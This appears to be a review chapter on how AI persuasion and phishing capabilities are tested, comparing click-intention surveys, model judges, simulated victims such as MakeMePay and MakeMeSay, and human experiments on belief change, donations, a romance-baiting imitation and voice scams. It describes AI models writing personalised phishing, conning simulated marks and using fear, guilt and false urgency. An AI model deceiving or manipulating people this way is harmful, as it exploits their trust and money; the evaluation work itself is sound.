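A precise field trial of AI-written phishing has to deceive hundreds of recipients, and developers must repeat it for each new model. Testers therefore often replace clicks with measures that are easier to collect, such as people's ratings or stated intentions, a language model's scores, or a simulated victim's replies. The value of these substitutes depends on what researchers have checked them against, which is often another substitute rather than clicks.

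### Saying that you would click

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers for their name, employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o used these details to write eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of personalisation. The researchers showed the emails in a survey and told participants they were simulated phishing, rather than send them to real inboxes, which would have meant deceiving people with the names of their own colleagues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The table summarises 1,436 answers.

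| Level | Details given to GPT-4o | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The researchers call the last column "click intention" and stress that it isn't observed clicking. Participants knew that every email was phishing, so those who chose the link were presumably guessing what they would do if they didn't know. The survey also didn't offer doing nothing as an option, although employees neither clicked nor reported in over 80% of cases in the 17 university drills described earlier. Having to pick one of four actions may have raised the share who chose the link, so the 43% doesn't predict how many employees would click.

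Comparing the four levels is safer, because the same people judged all of them under the same conditions. Francia and colleagues estimate that the odds of choosing the link were 2.29 times as high at level 4 as at level 1, but the share who chose it was only 1.35 times as high. Odds grow faster than shares when an answer is common. The odds estimate also describes the change for a given person, and the overall share changes less if some people would open almost every email and others almost none. The direction agrees with the Braunschweig trial, where personalised emails also did better than generic ones.

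GPT-4o chose the sender, tone and story of each email, so the levels may differ in more than the amount of detail. In 300 of the 358 level-4 emails, a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these. The published figures imply about 21% for the other 58, which is lower than at level 1. Fifty-eight emails are too few to show that the other details were useless, but the 300 that mentioned a coworker may account for the whole rise at level 4.

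Surveys can also collect people's reasons, which click logs don't record. Participants found personal details convincing when the details fitted their work and suspicious when they didn't. One participant who received a message about lesson plans pointed out that their job didn't involve any. About a third of the comments on personalisation were negative. Participants had supplied the details themselves, so an attacker relying on outdated web pages would probably make more such mistakes and gain less from personalisation.

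People can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants played a language model in training, to learn how such systems work. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by AI agents were 42% lower than the control group's, but they rated the agent in a hotel scenario as more persuasive (5.23 against 4.44). A tester who had only the ratings might have concluded that the exercise made people more vulnerable.

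In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), 24 people instead ranked text messages written for them from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they thought they would have been deceived. Ranking avoids the problem that two people may score a message differently even if they find it equally convincing. Participants often found GPT-4's messages more convincing than those by students, who had 15 minutes to write up to four each. But the mark is still a person's guess about their own behaviour.

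### Strangers rating other people's phishing

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had language models write phishing emails based on public Instagram posts, then had people other than the targets rate them. They recruited 70 people online and randomly assigned them to see either the AI-written phishing or real phishing from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group. Each person rated three phishing emails and two legitimate ones for suspiciousness, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

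| Phishing shown to the group | Suspicion of phishing | Suspicion of legitimate mail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

On average, the AI-written phishing seemed less suspicious than the legitimate mail, but the researchers' significance test doesn't show that this difference (−0.36) is distinguishable from zero. The test compared the two groups' differences with each other, so it shows only that people had more trouble telling the AI emails from legitimate mail than they had with the real phishing.

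The legitimate emails came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A stranger's work email from that time can look odd to anyone who doesn't know the people or the business, which may explain why these emails scored near the middle of the scale. Employees reading mail from their own colleagues have far more context. The real phishing emails came from a channel for reporting phishing, so somebody had probably already recognised them as fraudulent. Phishing that fooled everyone would be missing from such a collection, which makes real attacks look clumsier than they are.

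Raters also couldn't check the personal details. They could see that an email congratulated someone on a birthday, but only the target would know whether the date was right. The target might trust the email more than a stranger would if the detail was correct, and less if it was wrong. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a neutral recipient's perceptions, not as a measure of attack success. Strangers did rate these AI emails as looking less like phishing than reported phishing emails.

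When Hakim and colleagues checked suspicion ratings against clicks in the field, the two were only weakly related. No comparable check exists for the ratings in either of these 2026 studies.

### Language models as judges

People can't rate emails by the thousand, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that receives a message or conversation with scoring instructions and returns a number or label. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used three models to judge 17,916 AI-written emails. Each model answered yes or no on eight qualities, such as persuasiveness and a credible sender, and the majority answer became the rating. No model judged its own emails.

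*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses as its judge a smaller model trained on people's judgements of which of two texts is more persuasive. The model compares a text with a rewritten version in both orders, and the results are averaged so that a preference for whichever text comes first cancels out.

To check their judges, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had two people label 150 of the emails. The judges matched them on 1,173 of 1,200 labels, or 97.75%. However, about 90% of the judges' labels across the full set were "yes". If the checked emails were typical, a judge that said yes to everything would have matched the people about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

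$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If judges and people each answer yes 90% of the time, $p_e$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and $\kappa$ is about 0.87. That is still strong agreement, but the errors matter more for weak emails than for good ones. The judges answered yes 14 times when people answered no, so if people labeled about 120 items no, the judges missed roughly 12% of the faults that people saw.

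High agreement also doesn't mean that a label captures the right thing. Before comparing AI emails with real ones, the researchers had models sort 6,000 reported emails and keep those that were spear phishing, defined as targeted, personalised and manipulative. The models kept 3,937, and two people agreed with 99% of their decisions in a sample of 200. But when model judges later scored these emails for personalisation, only 8.6% passed, even though personalisation was part of the definition used to select them. The second test looked for names, specific interests or recent activities, so it may have been stricter.

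For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.89 between scores from a model judge and from four people in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta. The people rated 50 conversations, one by each of five models in 10 test cases, without knowing which model was which. The correlation's 95% interval is about 0.81 to 0.94 if it was calculated from all 50 conversations. If it was calculated from the five models' averages, the interval is 0.04 to 0.99, which is too wide to show how closely the judge matched the people. A correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so a judge that scored every conversation one point too high could still have a correlation of 1.

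Even perfect agreement with raters would leave open whether the raters can predict behaviour. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between judge and raters, and $r_2$ the correlation between raters and clicks. The correlation between judge and clicks can then lie anywhere in this range:

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If $r_1$ is 0.89, as in Meta's test, and $r_2$ is 0.22, the strength of the link Hakim and colleagues found, the correlation between the judge's ratings and clicks could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.64. A judge whose ratings closely match people's could therefore predict clicks fairly well, or the messages it rates highest could get slightly fewer clicks than the rest.

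*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people in online debates, where the person who started the discussion says whether a reply changed their view. This comes closer to measuring an actual effect. Models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply but differed on finer ones. New content and assertive language swayed people more, while models preferred replies that stuck to the topic and had certain surface formatting. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If the same holds for phishing, a model judge would underrate a message that plays on fear and overrate one that sounds official.

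### Simulated victims, turn by turn

Unlike a rater, a simulated target can reply to the attacker. In Meta's test, a model first invents a victim with an occupation, interests, location and cultural background. The tested model plays the attacker and has a goal, such as getting the victim to open a malicious attachment. It writes a message, the victim replies, and the attacker can use information from the reply in its next message. When the conversation ends, a judge scores how persuasive the attacker was and whether it reached its goal. Meta tested each attacker on 250 cases.

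Wan and colleagues write that a "judge LLM" plays the victim, so the same model may have played the victim and marked the result. An attacker whose style suited that model would then have an advantage in both the conversation and the marking. Wan and colleagues chose simulation because it is fast, cheap and the same for every model tested, and they acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

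The scores are now of historical interest. On a scale from 1 to 5, human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk to outsiders than models already available. That conclusion compares models, so it depends on tests with simulated victims ranking the attackers in roughly the right order, even if simulated victims don't fall for attacks as often as people do.

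OpenAI developed two simpler tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, a version of MakeMePay for the institute's own testing software, describes the set-up. The tested model plays a con artist and exchanges messages with a second model, the mark, which has $100. The con artist succeeds if the mark donates some or all of it.

Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?* reports that when OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, the simulated victim paid about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that o1 had become worse at manipulation, because a model gets no money whether it refuses to play the con artist or tries and fails. Meta avoided this problem for its own models by testing versions of Llama without safety training. Wan and colleagues mention no such versions of the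 competing models, so refusals may have lowered those models' scores.

In MakeMeSay, the attacker has to get the victim to say a secret codeword without noticing that it matters. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* uses a version with these steps:

1. The attacker receives a codeword that the victim doesn't know.
2. The two exchange messages for 15 rounds.
3. The victim tries to guess the codeword.
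4. A model judge decides whether the guess is right.
5. The attacker wins if the victim said the word before the attacker did and then failed to identify it.

The score is the share of games won, with one game for each of 50 codewords. A score of 40% over 50 games has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test can miss large differences between models. OpenAI played each of its 50 words 32 times, or 1,600 games per model, and reported scores of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1. A later run of 20 games in the UK AI Security Institute's version gave 35%, which its developer considered comparable to the published 30%. The 95% confidence interval for that run is 18% to 57%, so the result fits 40% just as well.

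Repeating the games reduces chance error but doesn't show how well the results apply outside them. A model playing the victim loses nothing when it "pays", because it has no use for money. Steering a conversation towards a particular word requires some of a fraudster's skills, such as hiding one's purpose, but the victim has no reason to resist.

TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a web page that tracks models' scores, says it chose the MakeMeSay test mainly because OpenAI had adopted it. The best score on the test was 60%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no update for 13 months. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do. TakeOverBench calls for new models to be tested regularly on people.

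Some developers have used such tests. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, refers to two human evaluations of persuasion.

### Whether simulated victims respond like people

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. People discussed a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. They rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. The researchers then replaced the people with three kinds of simulated target.

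One was a plain language model, the kind that most earlier studies had used. Another was a language model whose instructions included a map of related beliefs. The third stored its beliefs as linked probabilities in a Bayesian network. It split each message into separate arguments, updated the probabilities by fixed rules, and had a language model write the reply.

Moore and colleagues tested whether the targets were too easy to persuade by using a persuader that only repeated one sentence saying that the claim was true or false. They compared its effect with GPT-5's and then ranked it against five leading models. They also measured how much a target's movement depended on which side the persuader took.

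| Simulated target | Movement for the one-sentence persuader, compared with GPT-5 | Gap between arguing for and against | Rank of the one-sentence persuader among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 7.6 points more | 15.4 points | 2nd |
| Language model with a map of beliefs | 9.8 points more | 23.6 points | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 6.9 points less | 7.7 points | 6th |

The plain model changed its view more in response to a persuader that gave no reasons than in response to GPT-5. In one conversation about internet censorship, its agreement rose from 3% to 92% when the persuader repeated itself, while GPT-5 hardly changed it. A developer who relied on this target would have concluded that four of the five leading models were less persuasive than a persuader that repeated a single sentence.

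The Bayesian network gives a more believable ranking of the six persuaders, but there is no human ranking to check it against because everyone in the human experiment talked to GPT-5. Repeating a claim presumably persuades people less than arguing for it, but Moore and colleagues didn't test that.

Their other comparisons with people give mixed results. A model judge scored the Bayesian network at 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, real people at 80 and the plain language model at 65, but these scores depend on what a language model rates as humanlike. In a more direct check, the researchers matched simulated targets with people who had started from similar beliefs about one claim and compared their final beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian network and 14.5 for the plain model, a difference too small to show that either was better. Predicting each person's final belief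 from another person's gave an error of 15.1 points. One person's answer is a poor guide to another's, so doing better than this baseline is weak evidence of accuracy.

An accurate average can also hide how people differ. The researchers grouped 84 people by how their beliefs changed. Of these, 44 hardly moved and 40 moved by about 44 points on average. A simulator that always moved by 23 points would match the average but almost none of the individuals.

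Other simulated targets may be too hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment with a scripted, perfectly rational target. A second experiment used people instead, because they may respond to emotion or authority and may reveal more about what they think. A test with a rational target would miss attacks that work in these ways. Instructions can also make a target harder to persuade. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model became more resistant when it judged the exchange as an observer instead of playing the person being persuaded.

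Simulation can also change the attacker's behaviour, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in real ones.

### Rankings, success rates and screening

A simulated victim can rank attackers correctly and still give useless success rates, or get the average rate right and still rank the attackers wrongly. Suppose three AI models trick 2%, 4% and 6% of people into sending money. A simulated victim that pays them 20%, 40% and 60% of the time gets the order right but exaggerates the danger tenfold. One that pays them 6%, 4% and 2% of the time gets the average right but would lead a developer to release the most dangerous model, because it looks the safest.

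A correct ranking of models may be enough to decide which one needs more scrutiny, but estimating how many people an attack would deceive requires accurate rates. None of the tests described here compares several models on both simulated victims and people to check whether the simulation gets either right. Such a comparison would need a fair number of models, because a simulator that guessed at random would rank three models correctly one time in 6, but five models only one time in 120.

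Simulated targets are most useful for screening. A developer can use them to test every version of a model in the same 250 conversations, including attacks that no ethics board would allow on people. Suppose a developer has 40 versions, 4 of them much more manipulative than the rest. If a simulated test flags 3 of those 4 and 7 of the other 36, the developer needs to test only 10 versions on people. Some false alarms are acceptable because the human test will correct them.

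Tests with simulated victims can also miss dangers, which is a bigger problem. A model that can't fool a gullible simulated victim might still fool people, because the victim may not fall for everything that people do. For example, it can give in to mere repetition and still resist an emotional appeal that would work on a person. A low score may also come from the model's refusals, which an attacker could find a way around.

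Developers can make the screening more trustworthy with little extra work. They can include the one-sentence persuader in every test and discard any target on which it beats serious competitors. They can also use several different models as victims to check whether the ranking holds, and test a few unflagged versions on people. In the example, testing 5 of the 30 unflagged versions would have only a one-in-six chance of finding the dangerous one, but repeating this with each new set of versions would gradually show how often the screening misses dangerous versions.

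## Manipulative wording, changed beliefs and costly actions in conversations with AI

A conversation with an AI model has no click to count, so testers have to choose what to record. They can count manipulative phrases in the model's messages, ask people whether their opinion has changed, or check whether people do what the model encouraged. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues recorded all three for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so its results show how far the three measures agree.

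### One participant's path

Take a British participant whose topic is high-speed rail. She reads a proposal that the government should invest in fast trains between distant cities instead of local transport, and rates her support from 0 to 100. Suppose she answers 40, which is slightly against. The study then randomly assigns her to a side, for or against, and to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** she chats with a model that has the hidden goal of winning her over to that side and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
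- **Non-explicit steering:** the model has the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions forbid it to deceive her or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** she talks to no AI and turns over six cards with arguments for that side.

After at least five exchanges, or all six cards, she rates the proposal again. She can then sign a petition and give some of her £3 bonus to a campaign group. The petition and the group always match her final opinion. The group is invented, and she can't leave the browser window to look it up. At the end, the researchers explain the deception.

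In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up bonus money for a trial supply.

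The study counts two kinds of belief change. A belief "flips" if the participant starts on the opposite side from the persuader and crosses the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 49 doesn't. A belief is "strengthened" if the participant starts at 50 or on the persuader's side and moves at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 must therefore move 20 points, while someone who starts at 98 must move only one.

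The two kinds of action are in-principle commitments, which cost nothing, and monetary commitments. The shares below follow from the study's counts.

| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
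| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

### Counting manipulative wording

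A manipulative cue is a recognisable tactic in the model's text. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A model judge checked every response in the public policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of them under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

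The cues were more than three times as frequent in one AI condition as in the other, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. Petition signing differed by 1.6 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 5. A tester who relied on wording alone would have expected a large effect, though the extra cues may have had a small one.

Outside public policy, explicit steering changed beliefs significantly more than non-explicit steering did on three measures: belief strengthening in finance and both belief measures in health. Cues might explain the difference, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the judge. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than cues, since only one forbade deception.

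The researchers also compared the outcomes of conversations with and without particular cues. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more belief change. The model determined when each cue appeared, possibly in response to the user, so these associations don't show that the cues caused the differences.

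An appeal to fear can seem to backfire even when it makes people more likely to change their minds, if the model uses it mostly on people who are hard to persuade. Suppose 100 participants are open-minded and 100 are stubborn. Without an appeal to fear, 50% of the open-minded and 10% of the stubborn change their minds, and the appeal adds 5 percentage points in both groups. The model uses it on 20 of the open-minded participants and, because the stubborn ones resist, on 60 of them. Of the 80 participants who face the appeal, 20 change their minds (25%), compared with 44 of the other 120 (37%).

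The topic could distort the correlations too. For example, arguments about taxing private schools can easily lead to talk of a privileged minority, and people may hold weaker views on that topic than on others. Measuring a cue's effect would require telling the model to use it in some conversations and avoid it in others, chosen at random.

Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests, of which one or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The researchers left out rare cues, but they didn't correct for the number of tests, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

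### How far to trust the judge

All of this depends on how well the judge recognises manipulative cues. To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 labels on 499 responses. On clear examples labelled by university experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the cues it flagged were correct.

The judge did much worse on hard cases. The researchers took responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obviously harmless ones, and had two people label each. The judge matched them only 57.3% of the time. In a small further sample, experts agreed slightly more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than with the lay labellers (−0.046). The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. But 0.15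 is very low, and it may equally mean that there is no shared view of where a vivid argument becomes fearmongering.

Mistakes of this kind affect the 8.8% more than the 30.3%. If each of the eight checks wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless responses, together they would wrongly flag about 8% of them. The true rate is probably higher than that would imply, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the model merely helped someone decide. But one-sided advocacy contains more borderline passages, so the gap between the two conditions is more trustworthy than either rate.

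The 8.8% also doesn't measure how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, because the model still had a hidden goal. In simulated conversations, giving it such a goal without telling it to manipulate raised the rate from 1.9% to 22.3%.

Counting these cues can miss plainly stated falsehoods, which needn't involve any of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across these groups of persuaders, participants' opinions shifted more in conversations with more checkable factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). A model could therefore score well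 on a measure of wording while persuading people with invented statistics.

### What a changed belief shows

Changed beliefs are closer to what people fear from manipulation, but honest argument changes beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Their efficacy measure can't separate such influence from honest persuasion, so they call what it measures "persuasive efficacy." A participant who turns against facial recognition after learning that it has led to the arrest of innocent people counts the same as one who turns against it because the model frightened them with an imaginary danger.

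Ordinary argument could account for most of the effect in public policy. Under non-explicit steering, the judge recognised no manipulative cues in over 90% of the responses, yet 46% of opponents changed sides, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. Explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share only to 49%, and the difference could be due to chance. If the non-explicit model argued honestly, as instructed, the 3-point gap between explicit and non-explicit steering is a better estimate of what manipulation added than the 18-point gap between explicit steering and the cards.

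The result also depends on how the control group responded to the cards. The study reports its main findings as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in an AI condition by the odds in the control group. For strengthened beliefs under explicit steering, the ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. The model strengthened beliefs in a smaller share of participants in finance (49%) than in health (59%), but the finance ratio was higher because the cards strengthened beliefs in only 17% of finance participants, compared with 58% of health participants.

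Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the weak results in health may be partly due to stronger cards. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards claimed to summarise search results. People may find a story about someone's good night's sleep more convincing than an analyst's remarks on diversification. But the cards can't fully explain the weak results, because under non-explicit steering the health model was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants rated the health model as repetitive and less knowledgeable than the models in the other domains, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

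A neutral control group would make the results easier to compare. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a non-political subject, so they could measure how much a persuasive conversation changed people's views compared with no persuasion. Using both controls would show how much of an effect comes from one-sided information and how much from the conversation.

A rating taken right after the conversation also overstates lasting change. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect was still detectable, which is hard to explain if people had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

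### Whether people act on their new opinions

In the Google DeepMind study, beliefs changed more readily than behaviour. In finance, the AI nearly doubled the share of participants whose preference flipped, but requests for an adviser hardly rose. In health, explicit steering flipped significantly more preferences than the cards did, but it had no significant effect on either action. In policy, participants signed more petitions after talking to the AI, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant.

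Even the rise in signatures partly reflects the same change in belief. Participants see a petition that matches their final opinion, and a signature counts only if the petition also matches the persuader's goal, so people the model failed to win over can't count as successes even if they sign. Assuming that everyone who started on the persuader's side stayed there, about 77% of participants ended on that side under explicit steering, compared with 69% in the control group. Of the people on that side, about 52% signed under explicit steering and 49% in the control group. Most of the increase in signing, from 34% of all participants in the control group to 40% under explicit steering, therefore comes from having more people whose signatures could count.

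The actions in the other two domains are ambiguous for a different reason. Asking a professional about an investment can show trust in the model's advice or be a sensible way to check it. Staking the bonus was a reasonable bet, since the money could double, stay the same or halve, and over half of the control group took it. A participant could count under either measure without choosing the fund that the model was promoting.

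*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between opinion and action more directly, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the organisation and submitted the form. A short conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Support for the petitions also rose.

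Opinion and action both moved in the intended direction, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are too imprecise to show that opinion and action are unrelated. With 15 data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight it runs from −0.6 to 0.8. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. A combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. A developer who used opinion ratings to find the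 version best at getting people to act could easily pick the wrong one.

The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Before-and-after ratings mostly miss the second group, because someone who already agreed may sign without changing their rating. These people may be the easiest targets for a fraudster, since someone who already believes cryptocurrency is a good investment only needs a push to send money.

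### Real money for charity

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations to charity. Participants chatted with the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

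The AI therefore raised about three times as much, although that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more precise (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Most of this difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so an evaluation that recorded only whether people donated would have missed most of the AI's advantage. The Google DeepMind study recorded monetary commitments this way.

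In a separate experiment, AI also beat canvassers at changing political opinions, by 5.9 points. AI therefore outperformed canvassers on both opinion and action. This doesn't contradict the petition results, because persuaders who differ greatly in skill may rank in the same order on both measures, even though the ranking of similar versions of an AI depends on which measure the tester uses.

When participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This may not be very reassuring about fraud, because a fraudster needs only one payment.

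### Harmless requests from a false friend

Donating to charity is legal and kind, so donations may reveal little about whether people would comply with a criminal's request. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to fraud in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They imitated a romance-baiting scam, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI system built to text like a person, with typos and delays. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the participants, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

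Those percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Because the same 22 people received both requests, the difference is statistically significant only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The requests also differed in content. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, and some people may have had more use for the productivity tool. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have controlled for this.

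The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats. Participants reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human partners and sent the AI most of their messages, so it was probably the better companion. But the study was too small, and the requests too different, to show how much this increased compliance.

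Its conversations also show a limit of counting manipulative wording, because the scam relies on friendliness and has little need for threats or urgency until the end. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long scam conversations and ran them through three companies' moderation tools. None of the tools detected a scam, and every message they flagged was a false alarm. These tools mainly check for abuse and explicit crime, but a judge looking for the eight cues might find just as little in messages asking how someone's day went.

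### Calls and recordings

Phone scams leave even less time to think. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) measured what participants disclosed to AI callers without knowing that the callers were machines. The participants played company employees who had both sensitive and harmless information. Successive groups received stronger warnings about revealing data to strangers, which is a good way to learn how much disclosure depends on alertness. But the secrets were fictional, so participants lost nothing by revealing them, and their assigned job was to help callers.

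*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested how 4,100 American adults responded to recordings and transcripts of scam calls. Overall, 16.5% complied, and up to 36% did when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Compliance meant saying they would or might do as asked, so these figures measure stated intention, like the email surveys described earlier. A person listening to a stranger's recording also lacks the panic of a parent who believes their child is in trouble and the parent's knowledge of how that child speaks.

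### From a harmless request to a real loss

Participants in all these studies risk only pennies they received minutes earlier, an email address or a minute spent installing an app. Gressel and colleagues say their 46% reflects trust and doesn't predict financial loss.

The AI's relative advantage over a human might carry over to requests with higher stakes, even if both succeed far less often. In the romance study, the odds that a participant installed the app were 3.75 times as high with the AI as with the human. Suppose that raising the stakes reduces the odds by the same factor for both, and that only 0.1% of people would send the human their savings. About 0.4% would then send theirs to the AI. The gap in success rates would shrink from 28 percentage points to 0.3, but the AI would still succeed almost four times as often.

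Nobody has tested that assumption at high stakes. A large request may make people consult their family or bank, and a persuader who succeeds with casual requests may then fail. The petition experiments offer a little evidence about small sums, because some participants had a larger bonus to give away. With £2 to £4 available, the AI raised donations by 12p, which is 3% to 6% of the bonus and close to the 4.9% overall. That suggests the effect doesn't vanish as soon as the sum grows, but £4 is still far less than someone's savings.

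Real scams also differ from one-off requests in how they build up and whom they target. The 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said scammers let victims withdraw small "profits" before asking for more money, and drop targets who have little money or keep having doubts. Low-level workers build trust, then hand the victim to senior staff for the theft. Installing an app on request corresponds roughly to that handover. Because scammers select their targets, compliance could be low among survey participants but high among the people scammers keep talking to.

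### Other subjects, other countries

Results on one topic were a poor guide to results on the others. Gemini 3 Pro would have seemed barely more persuasive than a set of cards if tested only on supplements, but alarmingly more persuasive if tested only on investments. The cards were not equally persuasive across topics, so the study can't show how much of this difference was due to the model.

Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Outcomes in the UK and the US were more alike. According to the study's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between these two countries were non-significant, but its table lists 12 comparisons, 7 of them non-significant.

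These tests don't show whether AI manipulates Indians more or less effectively than it does Americans, because they combine all three conditions, including the cards. If 60% of people in one country and 30% in another signed petitions whatever they had read or heard, the tests would show a large difference even though the AI had no effect in either country. To find a difference in susceptibility, the researchers would have to measure the gap between AI and cards within each country, then compare those gaps across countries.

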